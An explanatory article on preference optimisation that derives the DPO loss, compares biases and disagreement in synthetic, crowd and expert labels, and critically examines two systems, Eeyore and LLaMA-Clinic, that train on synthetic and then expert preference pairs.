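# Combining synthetic and expert preference data in preference optimisation

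## Preference pairs, their sources and the DPO loss

A language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to make it a usable assistant, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Preference optimisation usually follows. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one judged better than the other, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. These judgements can come cheaply from another language model, or at much greater cost from people with professional knowledge of the task. Several projects use both. How best to combine them depends on the errors each source makes and on how a wrong judgement affects the loss function used in training.

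Each data point is a preference pair, made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Nathan Lambert points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown beside it. Both responses may be wrong, or both right, and a model can still learn from the pair. Annotators often answer on a finer scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", but training commonly keeps only which response they preferred. Comparisons are popular because people and models find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

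In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better. They used the answers to fit a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, and then trained the program to score highly. They needed feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and from 2022 onwards, starting with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, models began to supply comparisons as well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model but still needs preference pairs. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the two families of methods learn from "literally the same data". Anyone using either therefore has to decide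 who labels the pairs.

### Three sources of labels

A synthetic preference comes from a model, usually a judge model, which is a language model asked which of two responses is better. A crowd preference comes from a paid annotator or a user without specialist knowledge, and an expert preference comes from someone with that knowledge. Studies differ in whom they count as an expert. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs that several later experiments use, an expert is anyone with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has two labels from experts and two from crowdworkers.

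On 300 sampled pairs, *TaP* (2025) found that different language models acting as judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time. But models can agree because they make the same mistake. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists common biases: a judge may favour a response because of its position, its length, or because it came from the judge's own model family. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured biases of this kind in reward models and judge models, and reported an 89.5% preference for structured responses, such as lists, and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones.

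Models learn these habits in training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on pairs labelled by GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model whose training labels simply favoured the response from the larger of two models. The paper attributes this to the judge's preference for longer answers, which is plausible, though the comparison does not isolate that cause. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests the effect of bias more directly. In one dataset it gave the annotators biases of known size, and in a second, MultiPref, it used human annotators' existing biases on length and formatting. DPO picked up the bias, including the human bias, in every setting and with every model tested.

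Human annotators often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines individual annotators' labels in two datasets, leaving out pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent. Annotators split over the winner on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia. Half of MultiPref's labels come from experts, so its figure reflects both expert and crowd judgements. When the researchers sorted the disagreements by hand, differing tastes in length played a part in 38% of those in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Factual errors and other defects in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%, so carelessness explains rather little of the disagreement. A single label on a divided pair records one person's taste, yet the reward models that the researchers trained still gave one response a clearly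 higher score on these pairs, much as they did on unanimous ones.

Expert labels are scarce, and whether experts agree depends heavily on the question. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared, calibrated rubric to rate 360 model responses to mental-health prompts. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the customary minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they disagreed because their clinical outlooks differed. One put safety first, another keeping the patient engaged, and the third cultural context, so averaging their scores produces a position that none of them holds.

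Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found much better agreement. Three communication experts annotated 200 supportive conversations, and their median weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.58. It reached 0.77 on whether a reply offered practical advice but only 0.29 on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's experience. So experts agree much more about what a text visibly contains than about what it would do for its reader, and the psychiatrists were mostly judging the latter. Both studies collected ratings rather than pairs, so their figures apply only roughly to preference pairs. Kumar and colleagues also compared the experts' median rating with that of the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and got a kappa of 0.60. On that task the model was about as close to the experts as they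 were to each other, and crowdworkers were less reliable than either.

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates about AI feedback that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Human labels are more biased than this rule suggests. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from human feedback data, and the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Purely random errors would mostly have cancelled out. Among the psychiatrists, too, some raters scored consistently lower than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If a team hires a single psychiatrist to label its pairs, the labels will reflect that psychiatrist's school of practice.

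### From comparisons to a loss

DPO starts from an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. The model also uses one reward function for all annotators, so it cannot distinguish a pair on which their tastes differ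 from a pair of nearly equal quality.

The aim of training is a model that earns high reward without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same for the reference model, a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model from which training sets out. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts and over responses that the model itself writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are. To compute it, one samples responses from π and averages log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as π shifts its probability onto responses that the reference model would rarely produce. β is the price of each unit of that distance.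 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging it: a learned reward is accurate only for the sort of response it was fitted to, and an unrestrained model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Moving the log-ratio inside the average and dividing through by −β turns it into a minimisation, of the average of

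$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one. The expression is then a KL divergence between π and that distribution, plus a term that does not involve π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two arguments are equal, so the best model is

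$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1. The smaller β is, the more the reward changes the probabilities.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round that by turning the equation about. Solved for the reward, it reads r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a label through the model alone. Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

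$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where y_w is the chosen response, y_l the rejected one and θ the model's weights. The quantity m is the log-ratio margin: how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than of the rejected one since it left the reference.

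### One pair through the loss

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a force proportional to β times a weight, σ(−βm). The weight is large when the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round. For a single pair at β = 0.1:

| Log-ratio margin m | βm | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
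| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.10 |

At the first step the model and the reference are the same, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of log 2 (0.693) and a weight of 0.5. When the margin reaches 5, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight has fallen only to 0.38, because the formula gives a probability of just 62% that the chosen response is better. At β = 0.5, the weight would be 0.08. A larger β therefore reduces each pair's weight at smaller margins, which keeps the model nearer to the reference.

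If many annotators compared the same two responses and 73% picked the first, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1, and would rise beyond it. Most pairs have only one label, though, and for one label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. It therefore treats a pair that would split annotators evenly the same as one they would agree on. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point, that DPO is highly sensitive to noisy pairs because the model overfits to the pairs it has. The loss also depends only on the margin, so a model can lower it while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* that this drift can appear in a real run.

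The same formulas show why a consistent bias does more harm than random errors. Suppose a judge model scores responses exactly as an expert would, but adds 0.2 to the reward of any response with a bulleted list. Between two equally good responses, it picks the one with the list 55% of the time, a bias that would be hard to detect in a hundred labels. In the closed-form solution at β = 0.1, however, the extra 0.2 multiplies the odds of the list by e², or about 7.4. Real runs do not reach the optimum exactly, so this figure is only illustrative. Suppose instead that unbiased annotators answer at random one time in ten, the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model. A true preference of 73% is then recorded as 71%, and the apparent reward gap shrinks from 1 to 0.89, but the better response is still preferred.

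Collecting more labels from an AI judge reduces random error but not the judge's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) models this with a small set of labels that follow human preferences and a larger set that follow the judge's own preference function, which may differ from human preferences. Enlarging the second set only makes the estimate of the judge's preferences more precise.

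### On-policy and off-policy responses

The source of the two responses is separate from the source of their labels. Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from another model or an earlier version. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means from the latest version of the model. Lambert observes that people use it more loosely in preference work, for responses from the current family of models. The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model and then has people label them. Training on a public dataset instead is usually off-policy. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fitting the reference model to the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch between that model and the data.

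Off-policy pairs may mostly move probability between responses the model would hardly ever write. Including some of the model's own responses helped in Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024. But Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, learned from off-policy pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected response. The argument for this design is that the gap in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

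Whether expert pairs are on-policy depends partly on timing. A judge model can label responses as fast as the model in training produces them. Human labels arrive in batches, spread over six weeks in the typical vendor contract that Lambert describes, and the model may have changed by then. If experts label responses from the SFT model, and that model is trained on synthetic data before the expert pairs are used, those pairs are off-policy in the strict sense by the time training on them begins.

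## Two pipelines that train on synthetic and then on expert preferences

The mismatch disappears if the experts start only after the synthetic stage has ended, because they then compare responses from the model that their labels will train. Two published systems, Eeyore and LLaMA-Clinic, work this way. Eeyore plays a client with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise, and LLaMA-Clinic turns doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. Both are small open models, and both teams ran DPO on synthetic pairs first and then on a much smaller set of expert pairs. Neither team compared the model before and after its expert stage, so the evidence on what the expert labels added is indirect.

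### Eeyore: a simulated client

General-purpose chatbots make poor practice clients for counsellors because they tend to give sanitised, over-detailed answers, which careful prompting only partly corrects. In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded AI-written text and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on conversations between real people: Reddit threads about depression, crowdsourced emotional-support chats, and transcripts of counselling videos and therapy sessions.

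GPT-4o read each conversation and filled in a psychological profile of the client. The profile records personal details such as age and occupation, the situation troubling the client, the severity of 18 symptoms, distorted habits of thought such as catastrophising, and the overall severity of the depression.

Ten experts chatted with an early model trained on a first draft of the profile, and criticised the profile. At their suggestion, the team added marital status, counselling history and the severity of suicidal and homicidal thoughts, and dropped ambiguous or redundant items. GPT-4o then filled in the revised profile for every conversation. Six experts checked the results for three conversations each and accepted 85.2% of the extracted traits, more than half of them as reasonable inferences that the client had not stated outright. The team also removed some conversations because too many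 involved moderate or severe cases, which left 3,209. For supervised fine-tuning, the team put the profile in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and the model learned to reproduce the real client's next message. Experts had therefore shaped the profile and checked a sample of the data before anyone collected a preference pair, which makes it harder to credit the final result to their preferences alone.

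### Making the worse response by altering the prompt

The usual way to get a synthetic pair is to sample two responses to one prompt and have a judge model pick the better one. Liu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model was too consistent for this. They had GPT-4o check more than 4,000 responses against the profiles, and the average response complied with 96.0% of the attributes. Only 31.7% of responses complied with all of them, but GPT-4o extracted about twenty attributes from each conversation, so the average response had less than one error. Two samples would usually both be good or both be slightly off, and DPO would treat a label based on a trivial difference as a clear preference.

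Their solution was to make the worse response on purpose. For each pair they copied the prompt and altered 30% of the attributes in the copy, for instance by changing a symptom from severe to mild. The fine-tuned model then answered both versions:

$$y_o \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_o), \qquad y_n \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_n)$$

Here x_o is the original prompt and x_n is the altered, or noisy, one. DPO compares y_o, the chosen response, with y_n, the rejected response, as answers to the original prompt. Suppose the original profile specifies severe sleep problems and the counsellor asks about sleep. Under the altered profile, the model might reply that it mostly sleeps well. That answer is natural and wrong only for this client, so the model has to learn to reject it from the profile rather than from its tone or fluency.

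Researchers had also generated the bad responses automatically in earlier work on models that handle images and on mathematical reasoning. One advantage over using a judge model is that the label follows from how the pair was made, so a judge's bias toward lists or length is less likely to affect it. Because one model writes both responses, they should also differ little in general style. However, the method can teach a model to avoid only those faults that someone can write into a prompt. Changing "severe" to "mild" shows the model what it looks like to get a client's symptoms wrong, but Liu and colleagues needed people to show it what makes a reply sound rehearsed.

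Altering the prompt also carries a risk. The response to the altered profile may be one that the model would almost never give to the original, in which case training pushes down a probability that was already close to zero. To screen out such cases, the team computed the average probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) under the original prompt:

$$P_{\mathrm{avg}}(y \mid x_o) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_o)\right), \qquad \frac{P_{\mathrm{avg}}(y_o \mid x_o)}{P_{\mathrm{avg}}(y_n \mid x_o)} < 2$$

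where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. If the model gives the tokens of the good response an average probability of 0.4, those of the bad one must average more than 0.2. This is looser than it sounds. Over two responses of 40 tokens each, a factor of 2 per token allows one to be about a trillion times as probable as the other. The filter removes outliers and little else, which is what Liu and colleagues wanted from it.

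A second filter uses GPT-4o's score S for how well a response fits a profile, and keeps a pair only if

$$S(y_o \mid x_o) > S(y_n \mid x_n)$$

This condition is odd because it scores each response against its own profile. The bad response earns a high score by following the altered profile faithfully, yet such a response is often the clearest example of what the original client would not say. If it gets full marks, no response can score higher, so the pair is discarded. The model follows real profiles perfectly in 31.7% of cases. If it follows altered profiles perfectly as often, this condition alone would discard nearly a third of the pairs, including some of the best. Scoring the bad response against the original profile would have tested the contrast directly.

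To build the set, the team split each training conversation into three parts and generated a preference pair at a random turn in each. Of the 4,778 pairs, 1,933 (40%) passed both filters. The team then completed the synthetic stage with one round of DPO on the passing pairs, using the fine-tuned model as the reference.

### Ten professionals and 250 pairs

For the second stage, Liu and colleagues used Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, to recruit ten mental-health professionals, including experienced counsellors and senior clinical psychology students. Each held at least three conversations with the stage-one model, which played a different randomly drawn profile each time. At every turn the model offered two replies, and the professional chose the one closer to how a real depressed person with that profile would respond. If they marked the two as equally good or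 equally bad, the software picked one at random to continue the conversation.

The experts gave 317 labels. They clearly preferred one reply in 82.0% of cases, found both equally good in 16.1% and equally bad in 1.9%. The team discarded low-confidence labels and kept 250. The percentages imply about 260 clear preferences, so nearly all the discarded labels must have been ties, which DPO doesn't use.

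That 82.0% deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The synthetic stage had avoided sampling twice from the same prompt because the two responses would be too alike. The experts, however, compared two replies from the same model, playing the same profile at the same point in a conversation, and usually saw a difference. The comparison isn't exact, since the model had been through a round of DPO in between and people who are asked to choose will often find a reason. Still, it suggests that the responses were similar mainly in how well they matched a list of attributes, which is what GPT-4o was judging. The experts answered a broader question, and ordinary sampling seems to have produced replies different enough for them to choose between.

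Liu and colleagues take the same figures as a sign that experts found the stage-one model reasonably acceptable, with room for improvement. The labels are only weak evidence for this, because a counsellor may well prefer one of two mediocre replies. The low number of "equally bad" verdicts isn't conclusive either, because a pair with one bad reply and one slightly less bad one would count as a clear preference.

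Each expert followed a separate conversation, so no two judged the same pair, and we can't measure how far they agreed. Psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues differed widely even with a shared rubric. The ten experts labelled 250 usable pairs, about 25 each, so one counsellor's idea of how depressed people talk could shape a tenth of the expert data.

Training then continued from the stage-one model, which also replaced the SFT model as the reference, so β now penalised movement away from the stage-one model. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1 in both stages and trained for one epoch, a single pass through the pairs, each time. They stopped there because the model by then ranked 100% of the pairs correctly. However, DPO counts a pair as correct if its log-ratio margin is even slightly above zero, so this figure does not show how far the model has moved.

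The loss given in the paper takes a separate log-sigmoid for each response and subtracts one from the other, whereas the standard DPO loss takes a single log-sigmoid of the difference. As written, the paper's loss would fall without limit as the rejected response became less likely. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the team trained with OpenRLHF, an open-source library that has its own DPO loss.

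### What the evaluation of Eeyore can show

Fifteen counsellors and advanced psychology students compared the finished model with two systems built on GPT-4o, Patient-ψ and Roleplay-doh. Patient-ψ gives GPT-4o a model of the client's thinking drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy, and Roleplay-doh checks each reply against a set of principles before sending it. All three systems received the same profiles, which came from conversations the team kept out of training. Each participant talked to all three and rated them from 1 to 5 on five qualities: avoiding AI-like answers, using the language of depressed people, showing their patterns of thought, expressing emotion subtly, and keeping to the profile.

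Eeyore scored highest on all five. With so few raters, some of the differences were not statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues rely on effect sizes, several of them moderate or large. The result is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the evaluation compares an entire training pipeline with two ways of prompting. Eeyore's lead was greatest on avoiding AI-like answers and on subtle emotion, which the team credits to training on real conversations. That training took place in the SFT stage, so these leads could plausibly have arisen without any preference pairs.

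The researchers also built an automatic interviewer, a language model that questioned each system about its symptoms and thoughts, read the transcript and rated how well the answers matched the profile. Its average ratings, again out of 5, were almost the same for all three:

| System | Symptom severity | Cognitive distortion | Overall severity of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eeyore | 4.286 | 4.317 | 4.462 |
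| Roleplay-doh | 4.221 | 4.268 | 4.346 |
| Patient-ψ | 4.279 | 4.232 | 4.308 |

The largest gap is 0.154 points. Patient-ψ was slightly ahead of Eeyore on the share of symptom ratings that reached full marks, at 44.6% against 43.6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interviewer is not sensitive enough to detect what experts notice. That is likely, but the two tests also measured different things. The interviewer rated only agreement with the profile, which corresponds to one of the experts' five qualities, and every system had the profile in its prompt. It did not rate whether the client sounded like a person. An automatic judge of natural speech might have found a difference, but the study did not try one.

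Expert evaluation was too expensive to repeat for every version of the model, and automatic evaluation didn't show a difference between versions. The researchers therefore ran no ablations, which test what a component contributes by removing it, so we don't know whether, or how much, the 250 expert pairs improved the model.

A narrower test might have been feasible, because the interface that collected the expert labels already showed two replies side by side. If one reply had come from the stage-one model and the other from the final model, about 200 independent comparisons would have been enough to detect a true win rate of 60% with the customary 80% power. The experts supplied more labels than that (317) for training. Comparing the final model with one trained on 250 further synthetic pairs instead of the expert pairs would show whether the experts' judgement made the difference or whether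 any additional training would have had the same effect.

### LLaMA-Clinic and its teacher

LLaMA-Clinic has a different kind of synthetic stage. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that a hospital could run on its own machines, so that patient data could stay on site. They started from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The model takes the transcript of an outpatient visit and writes two sections of the clinical note, each from a separate prompt. The "Subjective" section covers the patient's complaint and its history. The "Assessment and Plan" section, which is harder to write, covers the doctor's reasoning and the treatment.

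The largest public dataset of such visits, ACI-BENCH, has only 207 dialogues, so the team had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 1,291 more from sample medical notes. The notes in ACI-BENCH varied so much in style and quality that they made a poor target, and some were too short to be useful. The physicians on the team agreed on a format that they regarded as best practice and described it in a prompt, which Gemini applied to well over a thousand dialogues, rewriting every reference note to fit. The team considered correcting Gemini's notes by hand before training, but decided that this would take too long and that the notes were good enough.

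Training had four stages. The first continued the model's next-word pretraining on hospital discharge summaries. The second was supervised fine-tuning on half of the training dialogues. The third used the other half for DistillDirect, the team's version of DPO with a teacher, and the last trained the model on the physicians' preferences.

In the common form of DPO with a teacher, outside models write both responses and judge them. DistillDirect instead takes the rejected response from the model being trained. At the start of each round, this model writes a note for every prompt, and Gemini's reference note for the same dialogue serves as the chosen response. After a pass through the pairs, the updated model writes new notes to be rejected, while Gemini's notes stay the same. The team ran three rounds with β = 0.1 and, based on its data split, about 1,358 pairs per round.

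No one labels these pairs. DistillDirect assumes that the teacher's note is always better, and the team checked this by reading samples in every round. The assumption is safe at first but gets weaker as the student improves. Once some of the student's notes are as good as Gemini's, DistillDirect will still lower their probability because the student wrote them.

Only the rejected notes are on-policy, although Wang and colleagues describe the whole method as strictly on-policy. The chosen notes always come from Gemini, and two models' notes differ in wording and layout as well as in quality. DPO can lower its loss by learning any of these differences, and the training accuracy suggests that it did. In runs with a single pass per round, accuracy reached 100% about halfway through the pass, when half the pairs were still new to the model. The model was ranking pairs correctly before it had trained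 on them, so it had not memorised them. It had more likely found a feature that marks Gemini's notes in general, though Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign of possible overfitting. Eeyore's synthetic pairs offer fewer shortcuts of this kind because both responses have the same author.

The synthetic stage worked very well by the team's own measure, ROUGE-1, which scores from 0 to 1 how many words a text shares with a reference text, here Gemini's note. For the version the team eventually chose, DistillDirect raised the score from 0.35 to 0.49 on Subjective and from 0.31 to 0.52 on Assessment and Plan. Before this stage, the model had scored below the original LLaMA-2 chat model, which reached 0.36 and 0.45 with no extra training. However, ROUGE-1 measures resemblance to Gemini's notes here, which is exactly what DistillDirect trains for. A physician who read the outputs after this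 stage found the Subjective sections almost indistinguishable from a clinician's work, but thought the Assessment and Plan sections still needed more accurate and concise reasoning.

### Instability in the synthetic stage

Wang and colleagues report several failed attempts before they got the good scores. In the first, they trained for three epochs per round at a learning rate of 2e-5 (the learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights). One 7-billion-parameter model's Subjective score fell from 0.35 after round one to 0.03 after round two, then rose to 0.45 after round three. Cleaner reference notes and a single epoch per round did not fix the problem. Another small model began to write Subjective sections when the prompt asked for Assessment and Plan, and often returned nothing.

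The 13-billion-parameter models were steadier but not immune. For one of them, which had first read the full discharge summaries, the Subjective scores ran as follows:

| Learning rate | Epochs per round | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 5e-6 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 5e-6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 5e-7 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

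The validation set has only about 20 dialogues, so small changes in these numbers mean little, but a fall from 0.54 to 0.30 is large enough to matter. The team chose the settings in the third row, whose scores never reached the peaks of the faster settings but did not collapse.

At the lowest learning rate, 5e-7, which other projects had used successfully, the model ranked 98% of the training pairs correctly by the end of the second epoch, yet its notes hardly changed. The average reward margin, which is β times the log-ratio margin, was only 0.25 after three epochs. At 5e-6, the accuracy was similar but the margin reached 12. With β at 0.1, these correspond to log-ratio margins of 2.5 and 120. Two models can therefore have nearly the same accuracy even when one has barely moved from its reference model and the other has moved very far from it. Eeyore used accuracy alone to decide when to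 stop training.

It is also less clear than in Eeyore what the reference was in each round. The team passed no reference model to its training library, which in that case derives one from the model it receives. The team trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The library can then use the model with its adapter switched off as the reference. If it did, whether the reference advanced from round to round would depend on whether the team merged each adapter into the main weights before starting the next round. This matters because β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

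### The physicians' choices

For the final stage, the team started with the model from the third round of DistillDirect and excluded all the dialogues that Gemini had written. The team wanted this stage to resemble real use, and the model could predict those dialogues much more easily than the ones in ACI-BENCH, which people with medical training wrote. Excluding them left 147 dialogues, or 294 prompts, since each dialogue needs two sections.

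The model wrote three notes for every prompt, and three internal-medicine physicians marked the best and worst note in each set. This is a different solution to the problem Eeyore's developers faced. If note quality follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of three notes differ on average 1.5 times as much as two notes picked at random. Reading one more note therefore gives the physician a pair with a clearer difference in quality, without the need to alter the prompt.

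The physicians could also make small corrections to the note they preferred, such as fixing a wrong fact. Without edits, an invented detail that appeared in all three notes would also appear in the chosen response. An edited response can be better than anything the model produced, although it is no longer entirely the model's own. This expert stage drew more from each expert than the other did, and some of its benefit probably came from the corrections rather than the preferences.

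The physicians were instructed to judge the notes on readiness for clinical use, faithfulness to the conversation and format. They were to ignore errors of medical knowledge if the doctor in the dialogue had said the same thing. This makes sense for a tool that records a visit, but it means the labels reflect clinicians' judgement of what makes a note usable more than their knowledge of disease.

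Temperature, the setting that controls randomness in sampling, is a further complication. A low temperature keeps a model close to its most probable wording. The team sampled all three notes at 0.6 in the first round and at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, one for each note, in the second. It observed that physicians tended to prefer notes written at lower temperatures. Some of the second-round pairs may therefore have taught the model little more than to stick to its most probable wording. Lowering the temperature has the same effect without any labels, and the team also did this, using 0.2 for the final test.

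The team ran two rounds of DPO on these choices, with three epochs in each because there was so little data, and otherwise used a setup similar to DistillDirect's. After the first round, two of the three physicians reported that the notes were significantly better and had fewer hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the dialogue. In one case that the team traced through every stage, the physician rounds made finer changes and did not alter the note's structure. The physicians' reports are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for either system. They are encouraging but weak evidence, because they are the impressions of the people whose choices trained the model and there was no count of errors before and after.

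The team had the resources for only two rounds. Most of the computing time went into the first part of training, on discharge summaries, but physician labelling took longer than any other step. The training on discharge summaries seems to have helped little, since models that skipped it scored about as well after DistillDirect, and one of them had the best Subjective score. The cost figures leave out the failed runs, so they understate what a team starting from scratch would need.

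### The reader study

Physicians who had taken no part in the labelling then read 40 new dialogues, each with separate notes by LLaMA-Clinic, Gemini and a physician. They scored every note from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use, without knowing who or what had written it.

The results changed a little between versions of the paper. The 2024 version had three reviewers, and 90.4% of their individual evaluations rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes "acceptable" or better on all three criteria. Its abstract gave the model a readiness score of 4.2 on Assessment and Plan, against 4.1 for the physicians' notes. The published version, *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), had four reviewers, raised the share to 92.8%, and gave both the model and the physicians a readiness score of 4.2. Because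 the model's 0.1 lead disappeared on revision, and the team had too few reviewers to run significance tests, the scores show at most that the model's notes were about as good as the physicians'.

Even that result needs some qualification. The three doctors who wrote the physicians' notes had also labelled the preference pairs used to train LLaMA-Clinic, and they wrote in the format it had learned. Other doctors might have set a higher or lower bar. The definition of readiness was also generous to the model. Reviewers were told to assume that they would proofread the note anyway, and could prefer one with a minor error if it needed less editing. In the revised study, LLaMA-Clinic scored slightly below the physicians on accuracy, at 4.2 against 4.3, and slightly above them on completeness. One reviewer checked for possible harm in the notes to which he had given less than full marks for accuracy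 or completeness. He found none in LLaMA-Clinic's or the physicians' notes, and one case of possible mild to moderate harm in Gemini's.

Gemini nevertheless had the highest scores on all three criteria. After three rounds of imitating Gemini and two of learning from physicians, the student came close to its teacher but did not surpass it. If the physicians' preferences had corrected faults also present in Gemini's notes, one might expect the student to score higher on at least one criterion. They may have corrected such faults, but the 13-billion-parameter model may have been too much weaker in other respects for its scores to exceed Gemini's. The study cannot distinguish these cases because the reviewers never saw notes from the model as it stood after DistillDirect. Including those notes would have given the reviewers a fourth text to read for each section, but it would have shown directly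 how much the physicians' feedback, the project's most time-consuming step, improved the model.

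## What the second stage does to the first

Neither Eeyore nor LLaMA-Clinic shows how much of the synthetic stage's effect remained after training on the experts' preferences. The mathematics of DPO implies that, under ideal training, the outcome depends on which model serves as the reference in stage two and on the ratio of the two stages' β values. Training is ideal in this sense if each source's reward can be recovered exactly from its labels and the model reaches the optimum.

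### Two stages in the ideal case

Let π₀ be the SFT model, r_syn the reward behind the synthetic labels and r_exp the reward behind the experts' labels. Stage one is ordinary DPO with π₀ as the reference, so it ends at

$$\pi_1(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_{\mathrm{syn}}(x,y)/\beta_1\big)$$

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling to a total of 1". If π₁ then becomes the reference, as it did in Eeyore, stage two multiplies π₁ by exp(r_exp/β₂). Substituting the first expression into the second gives

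$$\pi_2(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{syn}}(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_{\mathrm{exp}}(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

The expert stage adds its reward to the synthetic stage's rather than replacing it. Each reward is divided by its own β, so the experts' weight relative to the judge model's is β₁/β₂, which doesn't include the number of pairs in either stage. Doubling β₂ halves the experts' influence.

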